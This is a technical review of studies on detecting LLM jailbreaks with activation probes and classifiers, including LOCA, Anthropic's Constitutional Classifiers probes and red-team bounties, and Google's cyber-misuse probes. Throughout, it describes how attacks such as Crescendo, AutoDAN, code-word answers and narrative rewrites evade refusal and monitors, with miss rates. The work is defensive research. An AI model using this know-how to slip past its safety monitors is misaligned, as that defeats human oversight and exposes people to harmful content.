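On Llama 2 7B, the three most successful jailbreak methods shifted activations the most towards those of harmless prompts, as expected if a successful jailbreak also misleads the detector. On Vicuna, the three most successful methods (CodeChameleon, GCG and GPTFuzz) produced the smallest shifts. Vicuna's refusals are easier to get past, so an attack may not need to make the request look harmless. Seven methods are too few to establish either pattern.

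The paper also reports that GCG and PAIR left the refusal head in Llama 2 7B at 0.9997, almost exactly its normal level on harmful prompts, and changed the agreement head instead. These results are exceptions to the paper's conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal.

### The shift during the answer

A detector can also read the model's activations as it answers, which helped against some attacks that disguise the request. He and colleagues ran their probe on each token of Llama 2 7B's answers and show one example per attack method. With DeepInception, the probe scored the tokens as safe throughout, much as it did for a harmless prompt. With AutoDAN, the model began by refusing, and the probe scored those first tokens as harmful. The refusal head then became less active, the probe stopped scoring tokens as harmful, and the model answered the request. In that example, a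 detector would have done better on the opening refusal than on the harmful text after it. The researchers had trained the probe on prompts, so its scores on answers are less reliable.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained their probes on answers. They studied Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful request through several innocent-looking questions. They used Llama 3 8B and a version of it with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. On single-turn conversations, the probes classified 99.7% and 99.9% of tokens correctly. These figures may be too high, because they appear to have split the data by token, which would put parts of the same answer in both the training and test sets.

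They then ran five successful attacks by hand, because automated judges' verdicts had not always matched their definition of success. For each attack, they kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how many earlier turns they gave the model before it. The probe scored fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful as they included more turns, and in most cases the share dropped sharply with just one. With the whole conversation included, the probe scored the answer as more harmless than harmful.

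The answer's words stayed the same, so the conversation before it must have caused the change. Five attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they show that reading the answer doesn't always restore the harm signal.

### LOCA and the smallest change that restores refusal

Averages over many prompts can't explain why a particular jailbreak worked. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, which searches for a small set of activation changes that makes the model refuse again.

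LOCA starts with a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak of the same request that it answered. It pairs up their tokens and takes a list of feature directions from a sparse autoencoder. For each token and each direction *v*, it estimates the effect of giving the jailbreak's activation the refused prompt's value along *v*:

estimated effect = (gradient of D · v) × ((h refused − h jailbreak) · v)

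Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the jailbreak's probabilities for the first output token are from those of the refused prompt. LOCA makes the change it estimates will reduce D most, recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

Kumar and Ahuja tested four models on prompts from Kirch and colleagues' collection. They kept only pairs in which the plain request had failed and the jailbreak had succeeded on the same model, according to HarmBench's automated judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of 6 to 8 changes in early layers. Gemma 2 2B needed about 12 by layer 10. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 8B needed about 9 and 10, but only in later layers. Two earlier methods that they adapted for comparison usually failed even after 20 changes.

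In one case study, an AutoDAN prompt made Llama answer a request about acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests, at a formatting token after the prompt. The other weakened a feature associated with harmless coding requests, at a punctuation mark inside the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had suppressed the harm feature and made the request resemble a coding task. In layer 3, restoring refusal took five changes. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and the researchers think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

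The layer 11 result fits the view that jailbreaks hide harm. But LOCA changed only two of the prompt's more than 600 tokens, and it does not test whether the harm signal remained readable at the others. Its changes also show what is enough to restore refusal, which may differ from what the jailbreak removed.

Kumar and Ahuja caution that LOCA counts refusal as restored based only on whether the first output token matches that of the original refusal. Some jailbroken answers begin like a refusal and then comply. In about 10% of the eligible pairs on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma 2, the refused and jailbroken answers already began with the same word. On 50 Llama examples, they also had the HarmBench judge assess the full answers after 20 changes, and LOCA still did better than the two earlier methods.

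### Last-token probes on plain and disguised requests

In a May 2026 study, Doda tested whether a detector misses requests it would normally catch when they are inside a jailbreak. Doda trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, both plain and inside published jailbreak templates. The table also includes a second detector, described below, that reads the sequence of tokens.

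| Model | Last-token probe: plain requests flagged | Last-token probe: same requests in templates | Last-token probe: false positives on XSTest | Sequence detector: requests in templates | Sequence detector: false positives on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

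The templates raised the last-token probe's miss rate from about 5% to between 13% and 36%. Its false-positive rate on XSTest was already high, which left little room to lower the threshold. The probe first compresses the activation to 64 numbers. Widening this to 1,024 raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo.

Doda then searched the prompts that the probe had missed for the original harmful request, and could match it exactly in 35% to 55% of them, depending on the model. In all of those, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request. On Llama, the peak score there averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. These peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama's peak scores on harmless XSTest prompts also averaged 0.998.

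The sequence detector is better evidence that the activations still contain a usable signal. It compares how well two simple statistical models, one fitted to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts, predict the whole series of activations in the user's text:

score = (1 / number of tokens) × (log probability under harmful model − log probability under harmless model)

The detector was trained on the same plain prompts as the probe, but it caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreak prompts the probe had missed and flagged far fewer harmless prompts. Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the detector may have responded partly to the templates rather than to the harm.

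These results support the pessimistic view for probes that read only the last token, but they are evidence against it for the activations as a whole. Doda didn't check which prompts worked, so we can't tell from these results whether either detector did worse on successful attacks.

### Why a probe might still work

Whether a shift that defeats refusal also defeats a probe depends on its direction. If a jailbreak adds a change δ to an activation, the total of a linear probe with weights *w* changes by w·δ. If refusal depends on a direction *r* at the same layer and token, the refusal signal changes by r·δ. When *w* and *r* are parallel, both fall together. When they are at right angles, a change purely along *r* doesn't affect the probe. If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, such a change lowers the probe's total by 30% as much as the refusal signal. But a real jailbreak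 changes the activation in many directions at once, so it could also lower the probe's score by accident.

Doda similarly found that the average last-token activation of missed jailbreaks differed from that of harmless prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of this difference lay in the 64 dimensions that the probe reads. Choosing 64 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions at random would capture about 1.6% on average. The probe therefore picked up very little of what distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless prompts. A probe trained on jailbreaks could learn to use this difference, but it would also need training on harmless prompts in the same templates so that it didn't flag the templates.

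A jailbreak can also move a prompt away from refused requests without making it look harmless. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that, in models that take both images and text, jailbroken inputs occupied a region well separated from harmless inputs and from harmful inputs that the model refused.

Different types of jailbreak may change a model's activations in similar ways. Ball and colleagues calculated the average change that each type made, then subtracted it while the model processed other types. On Vicuna 13B, at most about 13% of previously successful attacks still worked on average, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. A shared mechanism could let many attacks get past refusal, but it would also give a detector a single pattern to look for.

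Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 study by Andy Zou and colleagues in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that this analysis covered only two types of jailbreak, and their own results suggest that other types weaken this representation.

Detectors can do better by reading more of the prompt, as SALO did. Some developers' probes also combine all layers, but Latent Guard averages over all layers and still missed many persuasion attacks, so reading several layers at one token isn't always enough.

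### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different predictions about the miss rate on successful jailbreaks when the detector's threshold stays fixed.

| Comparison | If harm stays readable | If a successful jailbreak also misleads the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks and plain harmful requests | Similar, low miss rates | Much higher miss rate on successful jailbreaks |
| Successful and failed attempts by the same method | Similar miss rates | Higher miss rate on successful attempts |
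| Attack methods with low and high success rates | No consistent difference | Higher miss rates for methods that work more often |

Suppose an attack works on 30% of attempts and the detector misses 5% of plain harmful requests. If the detector can still recognize harm from the model's activations during a successful attack, it should also miss about 5% of those attacks, which would reduce the attack success rate to about 1.5%. If every successful attack also misleads the detector, the rate stays at 30%. With most real detectors, the rate should fall between the two.

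The most informative test is to compare successful and failed attempts by the same attack method. A detector that misses many successful jailbreaks may simply handle unfamiliar wording badly, but then it should miss many failed attempts too. Results from such comparisons are mixed. In a small experiment by Hu and colleagues, SALO flagged nearly all GCG attacks, whether or not they had worked. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter based on attention blocked 42.5% of failed attacks but only 14.8% of successful ones.

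## Anthropic's probes on attacks collected by human red-teamers

Anthropic has tested activation probes on thousands of attacks by human red-teamers, people a developer invites to try to break its system's safeguards. The probes did well in both studies, but neither study reports how often they missed successful jailbreaks. The 2025 study combines successful attacks with other harmful prompts. The 2026 study reports an attack success rate but not which exchanges that rate counts.

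### How Anthropic collected and judged the attacks

The red-team attacks in the 2025 study came from a bounty program described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on text classifiers. About 183 active participants tried to get detailed answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The text classifiers guarding the model blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic. Participants tried role-play, ciphers, conversations that approached the question gradually, and questions split into innocent-looking parts.

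Anthropic graded the answers that attackers obtained using a rubric for each question. The rubric listed key facts drawn from the answers of a "helpful-only" model, a version without safety training. A language model checked how many of these facts appeared in the attacker's answer. An attack counted as successful if its answer scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer.

This is a better test of harm than Zhao and colleagues' check for refusal phrases, but participants found ways to exploit it. Some reworded a question until it seemed to ask about something harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. Anthropic believes many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the helpful-only model's.

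Rewording probably also explains why most attempts failed. In a random sample of the program's queries, the helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16%, and the ordinary model, with no classifiers, to about 14%, so refusal training stopped very few of these attempts. Most of the reworded questions differed so much from the originals that even the helpful-only model's answers didn't contain enough of the rubric.

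### The 2025 study: four ways to read a prompt

Cunningham and colleagues trained their 2025 detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts, and the researchers altered them with jailbreak templates, ciphers, other languages and prefilled answers. Doda's last-token probes were trained only on requests without such disguises. Cunningham's detectors read the prompt but not the answer.

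The mean probe uses mean pooling. The moving-average probe has the same training but uses running-maximum pooling, with this rule for smoothing the token scores:

running score(t) = 0.5 × score(t) + 0.5 × running score(t − 1)

The running score starts at 0. Three consecutive tokens that score 0.9 raise it to 0.79. A single token that scores 1.0 among tokens that score 0 raises it only to 0.5.

The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking the model whether the conversation contains information that could enable biological harm. It then reads the activation at the last token of that question. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant information at that position, which also works if the attacker has prefilled part of the answer. This takes more compute than the other probes because the model has to process the extra text.

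The fourth detector is a copy of the model's final layer, retrained to complete the same added question with "harmful" or "not". The protected model's own final layer stays unchanged. The copy takes the activations of the layer below as input, so it is an activation-based detector, but it has far more trainable weights than a probe.

The researchers compared these detectors with text classifiers of five sizes, all from the same model family as the protected model. They measured performance with log-space AUROC, which puts false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a set of requests that only seem harmful, so false alarms were probably more common than they would be on ordinary traffic.

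| Detector | Extra computation, illustrative | Log-space AUROC compared with text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to or slightly above one that costs 25% |

Cunningham and colleagues plot the scores without stating their values. The mean probe came last, and mean pooling also did badly in Google's test on long prompts. The moving-average probe was trained the same way and needed about the same compute, so most of its advantage must come from how it combines the tokens.

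Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The detector with one retrained layer had errors as large as those of much smaller text classifiers on data like its training set, but it matched a large text classifier on the test set. The researchers suggest that building a detector on a larger model helps it handle unfamiliar examples. The test set included disguises absent from training, so this result is relevant to new attacks, but the researchers don't report results for those disguises separately.

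### Working attacks made up only part of the test

The harmful test set contained about 4,000 prompts built from a fixed list of dangerous biology questions and another 2,500 red-team inputs that had drawn a harmful answer from a Claude 3.5 model. The researchers disguised the biology questions using methods that the detectors' training had only partly covered. They don't report checking whether the disguised questions drew harmful answers.

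An output classifier read the model's answers and labeled which ones were harmful, so the test set excluded successful attacks that hid the harm from this classifier. Anthropic later found that some attackers hid harm by making the model use code words or metaphors in its answers.

The probes also used activations from a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which might have refused some of the 2,500 inputs. Flags on refused inputs would not be evidence of how well the probes detect successful jailbreaks.

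Cunningham and colleagues write that their less compute-intensive methods lose little performance on red-teamers' prompts, but they give no separate score for those prompts. Detection rates on red-teamers' prompts and disguised questions could differ widely without the combined score showing it. Suppose a detector flags 5,200 of the 6,500 harmful prompts, or 80%. It could have caught all 4,000 disguised questions and 48% of the 2,500 red-teamers' prompts, or all of the red-teamers' prompts and 67.5% of the disguised questions.

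The same problem affects the comparison with text classifiers. A probe could match a text classifier on the combined set and still miss more of the attacks that worked than the classifier does.

The researchers also used the probe to decide which prompts a larger text classifier should read. The cost of such a two-stage system is

total cost = cost of first stage + share of harmless prompts passed on × cost of second stage

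If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as a classifier the size of the protected model, and passes 5% of harmless prompts to that classifier, the two together use about 5.1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every prompt. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. At some settings, the two stages did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed some of the classifier's false alarms.

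However, an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. The red-teamers had not attacked these detectors, and the researchers advised against deploying them without testing them against adaptive attacks.

### The 2026 probe: reading the answer as the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) responded to two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier text classifiers. Attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, such as computer code, and asked the model to reassemble them. They also got the model to disguise its answers, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the prompt or only the answer can miss the connection between the two.

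The new probe therefore reads the whole exchange, and it updates its score as the model writes. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4. For each token, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector ψ and calculates a weighted sum, or logit:

z(t) = w·ψ(t) + b

It then averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

smoothed z(t) = (1/16) × [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − 15)]

The probe's score is the sigmoid of the average logit over 16 tokens. Averaging prevents one odd token from stopping an answer. For example, if 15 tokens have logits of −2 and one has a logit of 10, the average is −1.25, which gives a score of about 0.22. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

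Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to score those paragraphs as harmful too. The researchers solved this by giving more weight to tokens where the probe is already most confident of harm:

loss = sum over t of weight(t) × BCE(y, sigmoid(smoothed z(t)))

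weight(t) = exp(smoothed z(t) / τ) / sum over s of exp(smoothed z(s) / τ)

Here *y* is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log(p) for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where *p* is the probe's score. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores.

If a harmful exchange has 100 harmless positions with a smoothed logit of −4, followed by 20 harmful positions with a smoothed logit of 4, the harmful positions receive 99.8% of the weight. Training therefore hardly penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. With equal weights, the opening would have received 83% of the weight. The same rule penalizes false alarms heavily, because in a harmless exchange, one position at 4 among 119 at −4 receives 96% of the weight.

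The training labels were scores, rather than yes-or-no labels, from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The probe was therefore trained partly to imitate that classifier, although training on ordinary labels gave similar results.

According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a digest of new research, removing either the smoothing or the weighting from the training roughly tripled the attack success rate. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse.

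A probe on all layers did better than one on every second or every fourth layer. The all-layer probe learned separate weights for each layer, while Latent Guard weights all layers equally.

### What the 1.4% is a percentage of

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, all aimed at getting harmful CBRN information. None came from red-teamers whose exchanges were in the classifiers' training data, so the attackers were new to the probe, though their methods may not have been. The test was also static, because the red-teamers had not been attacking this probe.

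The probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This is far closer to what a deployed service could accept than SALO's 10%, although SALO's rate was for the harder prompts in XSTest.

At this threshold, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. An exchange counted as a success if the rubric grader judged the answer harmful and the probe never flagged the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the rate is a share of all 7,000 exchanges or only of those with harmful answers. If it is only of those with harmful answers, the probe missed about 1.4% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer.

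The paper's description suggests that the total includes all 7,000 exchanges. It describes them as "designed to elicit" harmful information, not as exchanges that succeeded. It also follows the grading method of *Constitutional Classifiers*, which calculated attack success rates over all sampled queries, including those that failed. The researchers mention extra filters "to exclude refusals", which probably prevent refusals from counting as harmful answers rather than removing them from the total.

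If the denominator is all exchanges, the miss rate depends on how many of them contained harmful answers:

miss rate on successful jailbreaks = attack success rate / share of exchanges with harmful answers

An attack success rate of 1.4% means about 98 of the 7,000 exchanges had a harmful answer that the probe did not flag. The table shows the miss rate this implies.

| Share with harmful answers | Number out of 7,000 | Implied miss rate |
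|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 14% |
| 14% | 980 | 10% |
| 50% | 3,500 | 2.8% |
| 100% | 7,000 | 1.4% |

The second row uses the share found in the 2025 bounty program without a classifier. That share is only a rough guide, because later campaigns used different models and some different questions, and the researchers may have selected exchanges that were more likely to contain harmful answers.

In the older paper, adding both text classifiers cut the attack success rate from about 14% to 0.5% of the sampled queries. If the model would otherwise have given the same answers, the classifiers missed about 3.6% of the harmful ones (0.5 divided by 14). This miss rate is seven times the 0.5% because it is a share of the harmful answers rather than of all queries. The same calculation isn't possible for the 7,000 exchanges in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which doesn't report their attack success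 rate without classifiers.

The results for weaker versions of the probe do limit the share of harmful answers that the full probe could have missed. If removing the smoothing or the weighting roughly tripled the attack success rate, that rate rose to about 4%. These successes were harmful answers that the weaker probe missed, so at least about 4% of the exchanges contained one. The full probe's rate was about a third as high, so it missed at most about a third of the harmful answers. This rules out the possibility that, for these exchanges and this probe, an attack that defeats refusal nearly always defeats the probe too.

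The true miss rate could be higher or lower than reported because of scoring errors. The researchers warn that they may have underestimated attack success, because they graded the complete answer but counted a flag at any point as a successful defense. A user could have read most of a harmful answer before a late flag stopped it. But if the rubric gave a high score to a long, largely harmless answer, a probe that correctly didn't flag it would be counted as missing an attack.

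It is also unclear which model wrote the answers. The researchers name Claude Sonnet 4 as the protected model, but the red-teaming campaigns they describe involved Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the answers came from one of those models, Sonnet 4 was only processing a transcript of another model's jailbreak. The attack might not have worked on Sonnet 4, and a probe might detect harmful text more easily in a model whose own refusal has not failed.

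### How the probe compares with text classifiers

The uncertainty about the denominator doesn't affect comparisons between detectors tested on the same exchanges. If one detector has twice the attack success rate of another, it misses twice as large a share of the harmful answers. In this test, the probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5.

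The probe needs far less computation than a text classifier. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The researchers give no figure. A probe trained to find information about CBRN weapons might respond partly to the subject of biology or chemistry, so biologists and chemists could see many more false alarms than other users. The 0.1% rate on WildChat provides little evidence about this because most everyday conversations concern neither subject.

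The probe also made different errors from the text classifiers. The researchers used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the detectors agreed in ranking the exchanges by score. The probe agreed less with the larger text classifier than the two text classifiers did with each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. The probe and the larger text classifier can therefore each catch attacks that the other misses, although the difference may be partly because the red-teamers had been trying to get past text classifiers.

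Combining the two took advantage of this. The researchers averaged their logits:

combined logit = α × probe logit + (1 − α) × text classifier logit

Combining the two detectors gave a lower attack success rate than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. But the researchers chose the weight α to minimize the attack success rate on the same exchanges they used to report it, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well and α was the only number they tuned.

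Anthropic also tried running the text classifier only when the probe's score was high. This combination did better than the text classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

### The live test of the probe and text classifier together

Anthropic's full system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe on that model's activations scores every exchange. If the score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines their logits, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45.

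From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts to get harmful information, so the false-positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

Red-teamers then attacked the guarded model directly and could change their prompts after each failure, which made the test adaptive. Anthropic gave them sample questions and rubrics and offered rewards of up to $35,000. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts.

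The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Anthropic defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. No attack answered all eight at that level. Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and the abstract in the proceedings gives the same figures of over 1,700 hours and a 0.05% refusal rate.

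Three earlier systems, which used only text classifiers, went through similar tests.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
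| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it was the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the system in the row above, we would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the rate in the first row, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but red-teamers build on their earlier attempts.

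The protected models also differed, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems. Still, the result shows that adding a probe and cutting compute to about an eighth of the previous system's did not make the safeguards noticeably easier to break.

The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is not a miss rate. An attack that got detailed answers to five of the eight questions would not be counted, and one vulnerability could allow many harmful answers. The test also measured the whole system, including Claude's own refusals, so it doesn't isolate the probe's performance.

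The red-teaming does provide some indirect evidence about the probe. The text classifier only sees exchanges that the probe sends to it, so an attacker who kept the probe's score low would have faced no other detector. Over 1,736 hours, participants found at most one attack that did this and met the high-risk standard. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the one successful attack got past the probe or only past the combined score. But a probe that sends 5.5% of traffic to the classifier has a much lower threshold than one that refuses 0.1% of WildChat, so we should expect it to miss fewer attacks.

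More capable attackers might also do better. Participants in the bounty program had found no attack that got the system with two text classifiers in sequence to answer every question in similar detail to an unguarded model. But experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, which work on most questions in a subject area, using considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 study for a wider audience, makes the stronger claim that probes are harder to fool because attackers will find it much harder to manipulate Claude's activations than its answer. Neither study tested this directly. In the static test, the probe missed slightly more than the Haiku text classifier, and the live test did not separate the two. In He and colleagues' experiments, several ordinary jailbreaks changed the activations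 enough to mislead a probe, though Anthropic trained its probes on a wider range of prompts.

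## Google's probes for cyber misuse and what other developers report

Google DeepMind tested probes on two kinds of jailbreak and reported a separate miss rate for each, which neither of Anthropic's studies did. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work missed 2.41% of prompts built from published jailbreaks, but 42.46% of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as narratives. The researchers describe checking for harmful answers only with the rewrites, and it is unclear how that check affected the 42.46% miss rate.

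The probes guard Gemini 2.5 Flash against requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's 2026 probe, they read only the prompt, and they use activations from a single layer halfway through the model. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because a request to find a flaw in some code could come from an attacker or from the person who maintains it.

The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that became attacks over several turns. It contained no examples from either jailbreak set, so both sets test how well the probes handle disguises they were not trained on.

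### A window of ten tokens

The selected probe uses a form of attention pooling, with learned weights for the tokens. A small two-layer network first turns each token's activation into a shorter vector *y*. The probe then calculates a weight and a value for token *j*:

weight(j) = exp(q·y(j))

value(j) = v·y(j)

Training sets the vectors *q* and *v*. An ordinary attention probe uses these weights to average the values over the whole prompt, so the harmless tokens in a very long prompt can still outweigh a harmful passage. If a million-token prompt contains 10 harmful tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens have only about 1% of the total weight.

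The selected probe instead averages over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

window score(t) = sum of weight(j) × value(j) / sum of weight(j), for j from t − 9 to t

probe score = highest window score in the prompt

In the example, one window covers exactly the ten harmful tokens, so those tokens get all the weight. By default the probe has ten pairs of *q* and *v*, so it can respond to several patterns.

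The window greatly reduced the share of attacks missed when the researchers placed them before, after or among long stretches of code. The ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% of these long prompts. The selected probe missed 3.03% and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

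Kramár and colleagues did not choose their probe mainly for its performance on jailbreaks. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, a separate set used for tuning. They then resampled these results to see how much the ranking of designs depended on luck. The selected probe had a lower combined test error than each of four baseline designs in more than 99.6% of comparisons, but a lower error than the two other leading designs in only about half. One of those two had a slightly lower test error, but the researchers rejected it because its results were less certain.

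### How the threshold weighs misses against false alarms

Because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, the researchers counted false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as misses. The validation data contained everyday prompts and plain attacks, so the threshold minimized

validation error = (50 × false-positive rate on everyday prompts + 5 × miss rate on plain attacks) / 55

Under this rule, raising the threshold to cut false alarms by half a percentage point is worthwhile if it raises misses by less than five points. The combined test error also counts false alarms on harmless security questions, but with a weight of only 2.

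The table shows results at the thresholds this rule produced. The two text classifiers are Gemini models that receive the prompt and an instruction to judge it. They answer yes or no, so they have no threshold to set. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, and the researchers used it to search for better probe designs.

| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed | Everyday prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
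|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 11.48% |
| Same design, single-token maximum | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 0.5% | 11.48% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 0.1% | 6.56% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 75.41% |
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 8.20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 19.67% |
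| Gemini 2.5 Pro as text classifier | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 13.11% |

### Published jailbreaks were easier to catch than plain requests

The researchers built the larger test set by applying published jailbreak methods to their plain attack prompts. The resulting 17,108 prompts are versions of the same several hundred requests. The study doesn't describe any check that Gemini gave harmful answers to them, so many may be failed attempts.

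The selected probe missed 2.41% of these prompts, compared with 8.58% of plain attacks. If the jailbreaks had hidden the harm from the probe, we would expect it to miss a larger share of them than of plain attacks. But the probe may have been flagging the wrappers rather than the requests inside them. Like Doda's tests, this one didn't include harmless requests in the same wrappers, so it can't rule this out.

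Mean pooling did far worse. Its miss rate rose from 13.69% on plain attacks to 70.48% on the jailbreaks, probably because the wrappers diluted the harm score. A linear probe with the same training but moving-average pooling missed only 2.95%, so the pooling rule accounts for most of the difference on this test set.

Kramár and colleagues write that jailbreak success rates are extremely high in this domain, because nearly every detector missed at least 1% of the published jailbreaks. But these miss rates cover all attempts, including any that Gemini would have refused.

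### The narrative rewrites

For the smaller test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote plain attack requests as 431 narratives in which the request was a natural part of the text. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these, about five times its miss rate on plain attacks.

The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, each missed 8.58% of plain attacks, which makes their results on the rewrites useful to compare. Flash missed 20.65% of the rewrites, so the disguise made requests harder to recognize even for a detector that judged the text directly. The probe missed about twice as many. It reads activations from a middle layer of Flash, without Flash being asked to judge the prompt. Flash recognized many more of the rewrites when it was asked, so the probe's failures don't mean the model was unable to recognize the harm.

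Other probes also did much better on the rewrites. One used the selected design in training but, in testing, took the highest single-token value for each pair of *q* and *v* instead of averaging over windows. It missed 22.97% of the rewrites and flagged no more everyday prompts than the selected probe. AlphaEvolve's probe missed 27.61% and flagged fewer of both kinds of harmless prompts in the table. The 42.46% miss rate is therefore partly due to the chosen design. But the comparison uses only one selected version of each probe, and results varied widely between training runs, so it doesn't show how large the other designs' advantage would be on new rewrites.

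### Whether the 431 rewrites worked

Rewriting a harmful request as a narrative can accidentally make it harmless, so an automated rater compared Gemini's answer to the rewritten request with the answer a helpful-only version of Gemini gave to the original. In Appendix H of the study, an attack counts as successful only if it gets past the monitor and Gemini's answer is at least as harmful as the helpful-only version's.

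This is a demanding standard, because it tests whether the answer still serves the original purpose. The appendix doesn't report how well the rater agrees with human judgments, or how often Gemini would have answered the original request. If Gemini often would have, some of the "successful" rewrites didn't need to get past a refusal.

The larger uncertainty is where the check was applied, which affects what the 42.46% means. According to the description of the test set, the rater verified that the answers were harmful, which suggests that failed rewrites were left out. In the appendix, however, the check is used to define attack success, and the results table reports a miss rate.

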